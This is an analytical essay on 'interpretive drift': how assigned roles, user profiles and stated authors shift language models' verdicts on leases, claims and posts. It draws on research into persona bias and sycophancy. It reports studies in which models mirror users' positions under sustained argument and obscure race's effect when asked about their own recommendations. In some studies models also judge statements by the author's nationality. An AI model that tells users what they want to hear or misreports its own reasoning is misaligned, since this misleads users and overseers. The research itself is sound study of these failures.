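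Averaged over the models, the roles matched the benchmark's official answers between 63.6% (the feminist literary critic) and 67.7% (the tour guide) of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Upravitelev and colleagues measured agreement using each role's most frequent answer over the ten runs. Krippendorff's alpha among the 31 roles was 0.73 for Qwen3-14B, 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. Across all 93 combinations of role and model it was 0.42, so the choice of model probably caused more disagreement than the choice of role.

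The benchmark's human annotators agreed even less, with an alpha of 0.33, although its creators had kept only difficult cases. Upravitelev and colleagues conclude that judgements of narrative similarity involve genuine differences of interpretation. That seems right, but chance also contributed to the disagreement among the models. In repeated runs at a temperature of 1, a model in a given role gave its most frequent answer only 82% of the time on average, and gpt-oss-20b only 72%. Using the most frequent of ten answers reduces the effect of chance but doesn't eliminate it when the runs are almost evenly split.

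The feminist literary critic's low score may reflect a fault in the role or in the benchmark. The other practitioners' answers also matched the official answer less often when they contained the phrase "gender roles" (42%, compared with 66% when it was absent). Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that the models may have focused on themes that have little to do with the benchmark's similarity judgements, or may have produced valid interpretations that a single official answer leaves out.

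The stories are another possible cause, as acknowledged in the study, because such phrases may occur mostly in discussions of stories that are hard to compare for other reasons. The association is also weak overall, with no correlation larger than 0.046 in size, and answers that used the word "agency", also on the list of gender-related terms, were more accurate than those that did not. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

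The verdicts differ partly because "more similar" does not specify in what respect. A feminist critic may compare the position of women in two stories while a tour guide compares their plots, so they are again answering different questions. A more precise prompt would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

Research on human annotators suggests how to treat the rest. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people whether one sentence followed from another. Much of the disagreement persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or gave the raters more context, so careless labelling alone could not explain it. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that researchers should treat such variation as information instead of forcing it into one correct label.

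The evidence verdict on the lease can therefore be a distribution. If there is a 60% chance that a court would interpret "reasonable wear" in the tenant's favour, both advisers should report 60%, even though each would argue for a different interpretation in court. An adviser that reports certainty has changed the reading. With fiction there is usually no ruling or later event to predict, so a list of readings with the reasons for each is more useful than a probability.

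Disagreement between roles can also help identify unreliable answers. In the narrative study, the majority answer was more likely to be wrong on cases where the answers split. A majority vote of all 93 combinations matched the official answer 75.8% of the time, well above the best single role. On 400 new cases, it matched 70.3% of the time. The benchmark has only one official answer per case and may leave out valid readings, so better agreement with it does not necessarily mean better interpretation.

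### Whether the neutral reader is also a role

Someone has to choose the wording of a neutral prompt, and "You are an impartial reader" assigns a role just as "You are an adviser to tenants" does. Leaving the role out doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then relies on its defaults.

Those defaults can favour some users. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked models of that year to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some prompts stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or references to particular organisations, and some gave no sign of it. When prompts gave no sign of race, the recommended places had a share of White students or residents close to that of the places recommended to users who said they were White. White users therefore got similar results whether or not they mentioned their race,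 while other users had to reveal more to get recommendations that fitted them as well. The study tested recommendations, not verdicts on evidence, but a neutral reading of a lease could have similar defaults, such as assuming that the tenant has a steady income and plans to stay for years.

The requirement that all roles give the same probability still holds despite the objection, because the neutral reading is only a point of comparison. Researchers can test the requirement without a neutral reader by comparing every pair of roles. If the model gives a probability of 0.55 when advising tenants and 0.20 when advising landlords, at least one figure needs correcting.

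Agreement between roles is not enough either, since every role could lead to the same mistake. A model that gave every lease a 0.30 probability of being harmful would be consistent but useless. Someone also has to compare the probabilities with what happens later. About three in ten of the leases that the model puts at 0.30 should turn out to be harmful.

### Three tests

These cases suggest three questions to ask about a verdict that changes with the role or the user profile:

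- Did the model answer the same question both times?
- Would the reason for the change persuade a reader without the role?
- Does the answer state how it depends on the user?

An evidence verdict has to pass the second test. A landlord can assess the claim "Clause 14 makes the tenant replace the boiler", but has nothing to assess in "As an adviser to tenants, I consider clause 14 harmful", even though that statement is open about its dependence on the adviser's role. The reason for a recommendation may include the user's costs, and a reader with different costs can accept the recommendation as sound advice for that user without following it.

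One of the examples from Asaad and colleagues seems to meet this standard. DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as a neutral analyst, read a 2024 quarterly report from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, along with the profile of a user who wanted protection against large losses. The model scored the evidence at +0.20, citing revenue growth of 21%, but gave a personalised score of −0.30 and advised the user to hold. It attributed the lower score to the user's "tail-risk focus", the many risk factors, and an extra week in the quarter that had boosted revenue. Any investor can check the extra week, and one who tolerates more risk can disregard the point about tail risk.

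A role often says too little about the user to justify the recommendation. "You are an adviser to tenants" doesn't reveal whether this tenant has savings or has to move on Friday, so a model that recommends rejection has guessed at the costs. It could state the condition instead. Rearranging the threshold formula shows when rejection is the better choice:

$$\frac{C_A}{C_R} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At a probability of 0.30, the right-hand side is about 2.3. The model could therefore give every tenant the same advice, which is to reject the lease if signing a harmful one would be more than 2.3 times as bad for them as losing a harmless one. This advice states how the decision depends on the tenant, and the model can give it without a user profile.

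A model's account of what influenced it is not reliable enough for the third test. After requesting recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. Race had a statistically significant effect, but the models' replies obscured it. Developers should instead change the profile, run the request again and compare the answers.

### What developers have written down

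OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and parts of each are relevant to assigned roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions at five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. An implicit cue is enough to override a guideline. For example, a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction overrides a user-level default.

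The rank of objectivity therefore matters. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on an earlier version of the document, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level default. If it still has that rank, "You are an adviser to tenants" should affect the model's tone and emphasis without making its reading one-sided, because the sentence doesn't explicitly ask the model to abandon objectivity, as "Mention only the clauses that hurt tenants" would. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the broader aim as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda.

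OpenAI also commits that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalisation will never override principles above the guideline level. A stored profile could then change ChatGPT's advice about a lease, but it should not override the default of objectivity. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, other companies that build on its models to follow the same principle. It acknowledges that users may be unaware of a developer's instructions and have different goals from the developer. A letting agency therefore largely decides whether the tenant using its website learns about the model's role.

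This account of the ranking is based on the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has since revised, most recently in August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention new guidance on teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of the model's capabilities, but no change to objectivity or the levels of authority. They don't list every small edit. OpenAI said in the October version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, so it is evidence of what the company intends, not of how the models behave.

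The new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports. It lets companies that build on Claude give it a persona with a different name and personality, but it doesn't let them use the persona to make Claude abandon its core principles. Much like the lease argument, these provisions imply that a role can affect how Claude presents its advice but not how probable it says a harm is.

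The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, but not to performances that both sides understand to be performances, such as a persuasive essay the user requested. A tenant who reads "not acceptable" on a renters' website will probably take it as a sincere assessment, even if the developer intended the role as a performance. If the tenant cannot see the prompt, only the developer can make clear whether the verdict is sincere or performed.

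## When a different verdict is bias

A changed verdict is bias if the question has a known answer and the role leads the model away from it. It is also bias if an irrelevant fact about the role changes the verdict. For example, a model should not read a lease more harshly because its role describes a Buddhist, even if nobody ever establishes whether the lease was a good bargain.

### The least error that a disagreement implies

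Suppose 100 leases each give a definite answer to the question "Does the tenant pay for a new boiler?" The model answers it for every lease, once as an impartial reader and once as an adviser to tenants. Write $e_0$ and $e_r$ for the shares of wrong answers in the two conditions, $d$ for the share of leases on which the answers differ, and $w$ for the share on which both are wrong. Where two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is wrong. Where they match, both are right or both are wrong. Adding up the errors gives

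$$e_0 + e_r = d + 2w$$

and since $w$ cannot be negative,

$$\frac{e_0 + e_r}{2} = \frac{d}{2} + w \geq \frac{d}{2}$$

If the answers differ on 21 leases, at least 21 of the 200 answers are wrong, an average error rate of at least 10.5%. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it is useful to a charity that can run a model on 100 leases but can't pay a lawyer to read them.

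The bound applies only to the average, so the adviser may have made all 21 mistakes or none of them. The argument extends to more than two roles. In the earlier example, the impartial reader and the two advisers split two to one on 30 leases. If each lease had a known correct verdict, at least 30 of the 300 verdicts would be wrong.

Some of that error would exist even if the role stayed the same. In the earlier example, rewording the neutral prompt changed 9 verdicts, so two neutral readings would average at least 4.5% error on questions with known answers.

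The derivation fails where both answers are defensible, because it assumes that one of two different answers must be wrong. Two lawyers can disagree about whether "reasonable wear" covers a threadbare carpet without either making a mistake. Suppose a lawyer reviews the 21 disputed leases and finds both verdicts defensible on 8. Only the other 13 then count, and the minimum average error drops to 6.5%. The bound also fails if the role changed the question, since "acceptable to this tenant" and "acceptable to this landlord" can have different correct answers.

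### Questions with known answers

An early study, *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), assigned models roles and gave them reasoning questions that had little or nothing to do with those roles. Scores were 33% lower on average when the role was a physically disabled person than when it was an able-bodied one. Mistaken assumptions about disability affected the results on 96% of the datasets. The drop is bias on both grounds, since the questions had correct answers and the disability was irrelevant to them. The models are long out of date, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

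The study of investor scenarios by Liu and colleagues covers more recent models. It used 144 financial claims from the fact-checking website Snopes, of which only 23 were true. Without a scenario, the 22 models' average F1 score in English was 0.897 on the false claims and 0.489 on the true ones. Adding scenarios barely changed the score on false claims, but the score on true claims fell by 0.184 when the prompt described a retail investor who had once profited by following friends into an investment and now saw them buying into another company.

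In an invented example, a model that recognised 10 of the 23 true claims and wrongly accepted 8 of the false ones would have an F1 of 0.49 on true claims. If it recognised only 5 and wrongly accepted 5, its F1 would be 0.30. A change in about eight of 144 answers can therefore produce the headline drop in a single model, although the average over 22 models is steadier.

The same scenario had opposite effects on different models. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-14B's F1 on true claims fell from 0.50 to zero, because it labelled none of the 23 true claims as true. F1 rose by 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.13 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. A role can therefore bring a model's verdicts closer to the known answers.

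Surprisingly, the models mostly shifted towards rejecting claims, including true ones, although someone who follows the crowd should believe more of what they hear. The effect was also smaller when the scenario named the bias outright. Telling the model that it was a retail investor who easily follows others lowered F1 on true claims by 0.090, about half as much as the story about the friends. If the models had only been reproducing the bias in the prompt, the explicit version should have had the stronger effect. A plausible alternative is that a tip from friends and a surge of online discussion resemble the setting of a scam, which makes any claim look doubtful.

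The comparison is imperfect because only the prompts with a scenario included the sentence "Please take the scenario information into account", which told the models to let the investor's situation matter. That instruction makes the shift easier to understand, but it doesn't make it correct, because whether a company really turned down a deal does not depend on who is asking.

Some scenarios in the same study combined a role with an ethnicity and a religion. For several groups, including Arab Muslims and African Christians, the average shift on true claims was negative when the role was a retail investor and positive when it was a company owner. For American identities, the shift was positive in both roles. Religion and ethnicity are irrelevant to whether a claim is true, so these differences would be bias even without the fact-checkers' answers. Because the direction can reverse between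 roles, a developer who tested a religion in only one role could draw the wrong conclusion about its effect. The ranking of particular groups is not reliable because it rests on only 23 true claims.

### Motivated reasoning

People sometimes reason toward a conclusion they already favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A tenant who dislikes a landlord may accept a weak argument that a clause is void and look hard for flaws in a strong argument that it is valid. If a role had the same effect on a model, the model's standard for an argument would depend on which side the argument supports.

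Models do not seem to engage in motivated reasoning by default. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models from five families, without assigning them a role, and the models did not appear to mimic the human pattern. However, the information given to a model may affect whether it offers any opinion at all, and a refusal is hard to compare with a human answer.

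A model that isn't partisan by default can become so when given a partisan role. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged messages with and without persuasion techniques. Their endorsements became much more polarised when they played partisans, especially for messages that used the techniques. Models in a left-leaning role endorsed such messages less than plain ones, while the techniques made almost no difference to models in a right-leaning role.

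A reader could reasonably count manipulative rhetoric against a message or judge only its content, but the models switched between these standards depending on their assigned role. The experiment can't show that either role made the models less accurate, though, because there is no correct answer to whether a message should be endorsed.

### Political roles in content moderation

Content moderation is closer to a test with known answers, because people have already labelled the posts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models, three that read only text and three that also read images. They started with 200,000 short, computer-written descriptions of people and had each model take the 62-item Political Compass Test in the role of each person. The answers place each role on an economic scale from left to right and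 a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, they then picked 400 roles from the extremes and had the model classify the same posts in every role.

Average accuracy barely changed for the text models. On 10,000 statements, some of them hate speech, Qwen2.5 32B was right 80.8% of the time without a role and 81.3% with one. Llama 3.1 70B went from 78.0% to 78.3%. The image models did slightly worse with roles, and the smallest of the Qwen models lost 6.5 points.

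However, the formula for $d$ allows two roles that are each wrong on 20% of posts to disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 36.7% of posts as hate speech in left-libertarian roles and 31.5% in right-authoritarian ones, a difference of about 520 posts. Accuracy differed by only one point, because the left-libertarian roles caught more of the hate speech but also flagged more harmless posts. If a platform switched between these roles, its users would notice the change, but monitoring accuracy alone would hardly reveal it.

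Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of them as hateful. The table shows the share of them that each model flagged in left-wing and right-wing roles.

| Target of the attack | Llama 3.1 8B: left / right | Qwen2.5 32B: left / right | Llama 3.1 70B: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% / 47.9% | 54.0% / 37.3% | 69.6% / 51.0% |
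| Left-wingers | 60.5% / 42.0% | 48.4% / 35.1% | 61.2% / 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% / 42.5% | 44.1% / 50.4% | 63.1% / 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% / 40.6% | 45.1% / 51.4% | 55.5% / 68.0% |

The smallest model flagged more posts in left-wing roles regardless of the target, so the role affected its general strictness. The two larger models flagged more attacks on whichever side, left or right, their role belonged to. Correcting for strictness would not remove that pattern, just as it would not for the lease adviser who reacts most strongly to the terms that matter to tenants.

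These posts also show that the true error can be much larger than $d/2$. When the target was left-wingers, the left-wing and right-wing roles of Llama 3.1 70B flagged shares of the posts that differed by 19.8 percentage points. The roles must therefore disagree on at least 19.8% of those posts, which implies an average error of at least 9.9%. Measured against the human labels, the average error was 48.7%, because both kinds of role missed many of the same posts. The bound is most useful where no labels exist, but a low value does not mean that the error is low.

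Chance and wording are unlikely to explain these differences. Roles from the same corner of the political compass share a leaning but differ in most other ways, so their disagreement gives a rough baseline for how much verdicts vary for reasons other than ideology. On the political posts, the average agreement (kappa) for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.583 between roles from the same corner and 0.414 between roles from different corners. The gap was smaller on the general statements, 0.878 against 0.840, so ideology had a much stronger effect on the political posts.

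### When the label is itself in dispute

A fact-checker can usually show why a financial claim is false, but a label such as "hateful" depends partly on the person who applies it. Civelli and colleagues cite earlier research that found that hate speech has no universal definition, that annotators are inconsistent, and that their labels vary with their beliefs and identities. An "error" on the Reddit posts is therefore a disagreement with the people who labeled them. Someone could reasonably consider a crude insult to Republicans rude but not hateful, and the $d/2$ bound would not apply to that post.

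The political posts do seem more open to dispute. At least one of the 400 roles disagreed with the others on 84% to 96% of them, depending on the text model, compared with 41% to 48% of the general statements. Both ranges exaggerate the disagreement, because a single dissenting role is enough to count. The difference between them is more informative, but it could mean either that political posts are more ambiguous or that political roles have more influence on political subjects.

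The two larger models flagged an attack more readily when it targeted the side their role belonged to. This is hard to defend, even with disputed labels. A moderator may choose a strict or lenient standard but should apply it to both sides, because the moderator's own side has no bearing on whether a post is hateful.

One defence is that people recognise insults aimed at their own group that outsiders miss, so a model given that role may be detecting a real insult. If so, pointing out the coded phrase should also change the neutral reader's verdict. The posts attacking each side were different, which makes it difficult to compare how severe the attacks were. A cleaner experiment would swap "Democrats" and "Republicans" in each post and check whether the verdict in a given role changes.

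Civelli and colleagues chose extreme roles to maximise the contrast, and an ordinary description of a person would probably have less effect. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Idefics3 families, which are now at least two generations old. A platform's current model may or may not have the same bias, but the platform could find out by applying the same method to a few hundred of its own posts.

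### When the supposed author changes the verdict

Another experiment keeps the reader's role the same and changes only the supposed author of the text. It tests whether a fact with no bearing on the question can change a verdict, though this is not interpretive drift as defined here. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 controversial topics, 4,800 in all. All four then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten descriptions of its source, which produced 192,000 ratings.

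One description gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. Models had written all the statements, so most of these attributions were false. The strength of the design is that the wording of a statement stayed the same whatever source the prompt named.

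When no source was given, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model wrote the statements and whichever rated them. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest drop, 6.2 points over the whole set. On international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), its agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. The drop was 2.6 points for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral's model, though the latter was not statistically significant.

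In the most striking example, DeepSeek Reasoner scored its agreement with a statement by Grok 2 in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. The score was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation for the high score was about the coherence of the argument, while its explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China.

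An author's identity can matter when readers have to take the author's word for something. If someone writes that a boiler is in good condition, it matters whether the writer is a gas engineer or the landlord. The statement about Taiwan, however, is an argument, and anyone can assess the reasons it gives. The second explanation instead addressed whether a Chinese person would be expected to make the statement. That also relies on a stereotype, since people in China do not all hold one opinion.

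A fall from 85% to 0% is far from typical. Germani and Spitale chose it to illustrate the effect, and the average drop on international politics was less than a third as large. Ratings also varied more on Taiwan than on any other topic. With no source given, DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement with Grok 2's statements about Taiwan was only 56%. In a second example, a similar statement scored 50% with no source and 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek Reasoner itself as the author. Its stated reason for the 0% was that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

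The effect seems to depend on what the model associates with a country's position on a particular conflict, so it would also be too simple to call it a uniform bias against Chinese authors. On Ukraine, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 23.2 points for a Chinese author. On Gaza, it rose by 1.2 points for a Chinese author and fell by 1.5 points for an American one, and Mistral's model shifted in the same directions.

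### When the verdict follows the user's side

The person asking often has a stake in the verdict. A landlord may write "I think this repair clause is fair. Is it?", and the tenant may write "I think this repair clause is unfair. Is it?" Neither message gives any information about the clause, so the model should assess it the same way for both. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear.

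In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) with establishing that models trained to follow instructions systematically favour a user's beliefs over the truth. They also report that Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models protect the user's desired self-image 45 percentage points more than people do. That finding is more about flattery than about reading documents, but it is relevant here because someone who asks a model to settle a dispute usually wants to hear that they behaved well.

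Nogueira and colleagues measured how often a model's position follows the user's by testing 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. A second model played the user over five turns, and in separate conversations it agreed with a claim, disagreed with it, or was undecided. In half of the tests the simulated user asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, and in the other half it argued its side without asking. A third model classified the assistant's final reply. The assistant's position counted as following the user's if it supported the claim when the user did and opposed it when the user did.

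For the median assistant, this happened on 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and on 79% when the user argued. The paper's summary describes the second rate as two to three times the first, but the medians differ by a factor of only about 1.6. Most models that seemed to have opinions when asked ended up mirroring the user under sustained argument. Using a more capable model to simulate the user seemed to matter only when the assistant already had an opinion.

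Most of the 38 questions do not have correct answers. Fifteen concern political values, such as the death penalty, eleven concern Brazil's economy, six are philosophical, and only six are matters of scientific consensus, such as whether vaccines are safe. If all 38 had correct answers, following the user on half of them would mean an average error of at least 25% across the two users. For the 32 that are not matters of scientific consensus, the evidence of bias is that the position changed with the user, whatever the right position may be.

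The 79% figure probably overstates the bias, because the arguing user also supplied facts and reasons. A model given only one side's case may be right to move towards it. The judging model also counted a concession as agreement, and a polite debater may concede a good point without changing position. To isolate the effect of the user's stake, both users would have to present the same arguments and differ only in which side they say they are on.

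Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came close to this with questions that have known answers. They gave eight models 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, on subjects such as medicine, logic and everyday knowledge. They then paired each model's answer to a question with a different answer from another model, arranging the pairs so that the tested model was right in about half of them, or slightly fewer for two models.

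The tested model then either heard the competing answer from a user, as an objection to what it had just said, or saw both answers in a single prompt and had to judge which was more accurate. Models accepted the same competing answer more often when a user raised it. They also accepted it more often when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual remarks such as "I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formal critiques did, despite offering little or no justification.

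This is good evidence that the form of a conversation affects verdicts on questions with correct answers. It is weaker evidence that the user's stake affects them, because the order changed too. In the conversation, the model answered before it saw the objection, whereas the single prompt presented both answers together. A control in which the objection came from a neutral document at the same point in the conversation would separate the effect of the order from the effect of a user disagreeing.

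A tenant might argue with a correct verdict on the lease until the model changes it. The new verdict may be better if the tenant has found a clause that the model overlooked, but repeating that the lease seems fair adds nothing relevant. One way to check the verdict is to open a new conversation and present the lease with the arguments for both readings, without saying which one the tenant prefers.

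### Between stereotype and personalisation

Some facts about a user don't affect what a document means but can matter when giving advice. A person's race cannot change the terms of a lease, but someone moving to a new city may want to live near people who share their background. Advice that takes race into account can therefore help the user or stereotype them, and the recommendation alone may not show which.

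Kantharuban and colleagues use the user's intention to decide whether a different answer is bias. A user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" has asked the model to take race into account, but a user who mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities has not. An unbiased model would ignore race in the second case. Across about 120,000 requests to seven models, the recommendations shifted towards the user's presumed race in both cases, though less when the prompt only hinted at it. References to organisations and activities had a consistent effect, while the effect of dialect was very small and only sometimes statistically significant.

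The explanations that came with the recommendations changed even when the prompts differed only in dialect. The prospective students had similar test results and the same worries about cost, but the replies emphasized lenient admissions more for those who wrote in a Hispanic dialect and part-time work more for those who wrote in a Black dialect. People looking for a home all stated the same transport needs, yet the replies stressed buses and the subway for Black users and access by car for Asian users. These are clearer cases of bias than the lists of universities, because the users had already supplied the relevant facts and the model could only guess at anything more from their dialect.

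A model can personalise its answers badly even when a user asks it to. For users who said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations covered more than half. A narrow list sends everyone in a group to the same few places, whatever else they asked for. The users made race relevant to these requests, but Llama gave it too much weight compared with their other preferences.

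The user's intention is a sensible dividing line only if a model takes into account what users say about themselves. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this in 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open-weight models. In some conversations, the user began by stating their age, gender, race or economic status. The user then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of which are stereotypically associated with a particular group. To find out what the model had inferred about the user, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity, and also asked the model directly which group the user belonged to.

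When users said nothing about themselves, all three models inferred details about them from stereotypes, especially their gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the user had said otherwise. When one simulated user introduced himself as a man and then talked about designing clothes, Gemma 2 9B responded as if he were a woman. Users therefore can't be sure that a model will follow what they plainly state instead of a stereotype, at least with models of this size.

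Neither study tested how models read documents, and a model can infer something about a user without changing its verdict. Together, though, the studies suggest how a lease service could go wrong without anyone assigning it a role. A tenant's dialect or hobbies could lead the model to infer a low income, and that inference could make its advice more cautious. Income does matter to the advice, but the model would be relying on a guess when it could have asked the tenant. If the guess also led the model to judge the lease as harsher, its reading of the evidence would be biased too.

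## Roles that take a side

A tenant preparing for a dispute may ask a model for the strongest case that the lease is unfair. The reply should focus on clause 14, which makes the tenant replace the boiler. A brief like this may leave out clause 22, which caps the tenant's repair bills, but it should not misquote clause 14. Courts accept one-sided briefs because the other party submits one too and a judge reads both.

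A one-sided brief misleads when readers take it for an impartial finding. If a renters' website prints one under the heading "Our assessment", the model has done what the developer asked, and the mistake is in the heading. A different problem arises when the prompt asks for an impartial judgement and the role still biases it, which a change of heading can't correct. To check for this bias, a developer can ask the model for a brief and for the probability that the lease will harm the tenant, first as an adviser to tenants and then as an adviser to landlords. If the briefs are one-sided but the probabilities are the same, the role has changed the model's argument without changing its judgement.

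### How taking a side affects people

People also read differently when given a role, and experiments on them help show which stage of the process the role affects. In Anderson and Pichert's *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, a 1977 report published as a journal article the next year, students read a 373-word story about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's house. The story includes details that matter to a burglar, such as a coin collection and a colour television, and details that matter to a home buyer, such as a leaky roof and a damp basement. Each student read it as either a burglar or a home buyer, spent twelve minutes on a vocabulary test, and then wrote down all they could remember.

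In the second of two experiments, 16 students read a story as either burglars or buyers. The burglars recalled 68% of the details important to a burglar and 40% of those important to a buyer. The buyers recalled 51% of the burglar details and 59% of the buyer details. The students then switched roles and tried again without seeing the story. Their recall rose 10 percentage points for details that had just become important and fell 21 points for details that no longer were. The first experiment had 39 students, some of whom kept their role for the second attempt. Students who switched gained 7.1 points on the newly important details, while those who did not switch lost 2.9 points on the details that were still unimportant to them, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain.

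The role therefore affected what students reported as well as what they noticed. In interviews, all twelve who gave a usable answer said they had looked for details that suited the role. Yet some of what they left out was still in memory. One student remembered the damp basement only while mentally searching the house for faults. The effect may be short-lived, since *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text* (Baillet and Keenan, 1986) found it immediately after the first recall but not a week later.

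The results on memory don't apply when the lease is still in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to remember it, but the caution about omissions still applies. If a model acting as the tenants' adviser never mentions clause 22, it may have missed the clause, or it may have processed it and left it out because the role made it seem irrelevant. To check, the developer can ask the model about clause 22 directly.

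*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether a role affects how people interpret evidence. Participants read the same materials on a lawsuit over a road accident, then negotiated as plaintiff or defendant. Some learned their side before reading and others afterwards. Those who learned it before reading were less likely to settle. Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated, so a general wish to drive a hard bargain cannot explain the difference. More likely, people who already had a side read the evidence in its favour. A later review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

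Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side before reading the case again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. For a model, the equivalent of assigning sides after the reading would be to put the role after the document, which is one possible remedy for drift.

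The participants in these negotiations played the parties themselves. Spamann (2024), discussing this research, repeats a warning by Eigen and Listokin that being a party and being an advocate might involve different psychological processes. A party gains directly from winning, whereas a lawyer also has to tell the client when a case is weak. Lawyers still seem to be biased towards their own side, however. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 law students to act as counsel for one side of an injury case, report that earlier research found lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. A model could also respond differently to "I am the tenant", which describes a party, and "You are an adviser to tenants", which assigns an advocate's role.

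Forensic experts are a closer comparison, because their job is to judge rather than argue. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Experts on the prosecution's side tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference between the sides for a single offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts.

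A 15-minute briefing from a lawyer was enough to produce this, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Experts on the prosecution's side then scored offenders about three points higher on a psychopathy checklist. A blog summary, RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), adds that the checklist showed clear effects in three of the cases. In those three, more than a quarter of the pairs of opposing experts differed by over six points in the expected direction, a gap that would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

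In practice, lawyers may also hire experts who already lean their way. The experiment rules out that explanation because it randomly assigned experts to sides. Pay, the hope of more work, and loyalty to a colleague remain possible causes. A model has no fee or career to protect, but developers train models to follow prompts and satisfy users, which could produce similar verdicts. One advantage of testing models is that the same model can judge each file for both sides in separate conversations, whereas each expert worked for only one side.

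According to a Palo Alto University guide for forensic psychologists, the bias was weaker on the Static-99R than on the psychopathy checklist, which is less structured and requires more subjective judgement. This finding supports the idea, raised by the audit of company filings, that drift is larger where a task leaves more room for interpretation. It is better evidence than the audit's comparison of different kinds of document, because the same experts scored the same offenders with both instruments.

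An expert can also help one side without changing the score. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that defence evaluators were more likely to favour reporting the five-year reoffending rate for similar offenders, and prosecution evaluators the ten-year rate. Both figures can be accurate. Similarly, an adviser to landlords might give the chance of a large repair bill in the first year of a lease, while an adviser to tenants might give it for the whole term. The question should therefore specify the period.

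### A change of method or a change of side

A role can specify how the model should read a document without specifying which party to favour. "Read every term narrowly", for example, may change many verdicts. Suppose one clause of a lease makes the tenant repair "fixtures", another makes the landlord repair "the structure", and whatever a clause does not cover falls to the other party. If the boiler is arguably a fixture and the windows are arguably part of the structure, a narrow reading makes the landlord repair the boiler and the tenant repair the windows.

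| How the model reads | Who pays for the boiler | Who pays for the windows |
|---|---|---|
| Every term narrowly | Landlord | Tenant |
| Every term broadly | Tenant | Landlord |
| For the tenant | Landlord | Landlord |
| For the landlord | Tenant | Tenant |

A reader who takes a side changes how they interpret terms so that they help the same party each time. Suppose a lease requires the tenant to repair fixtures and the landlord to repair the structure. Someone who reads every term narrowly helps the tenant on the first clause and the landlord on the second. A tenants' adviser reads "fixtures" narrowly but "structure" broadly, which helps the tenant both times. A single clause can't distinguish these two readers, since both would say that the boiler isn't a fixture and the tenant doesn't have to repair it. Researchers need pairs of clauses that place similar burdens on opposite parties.

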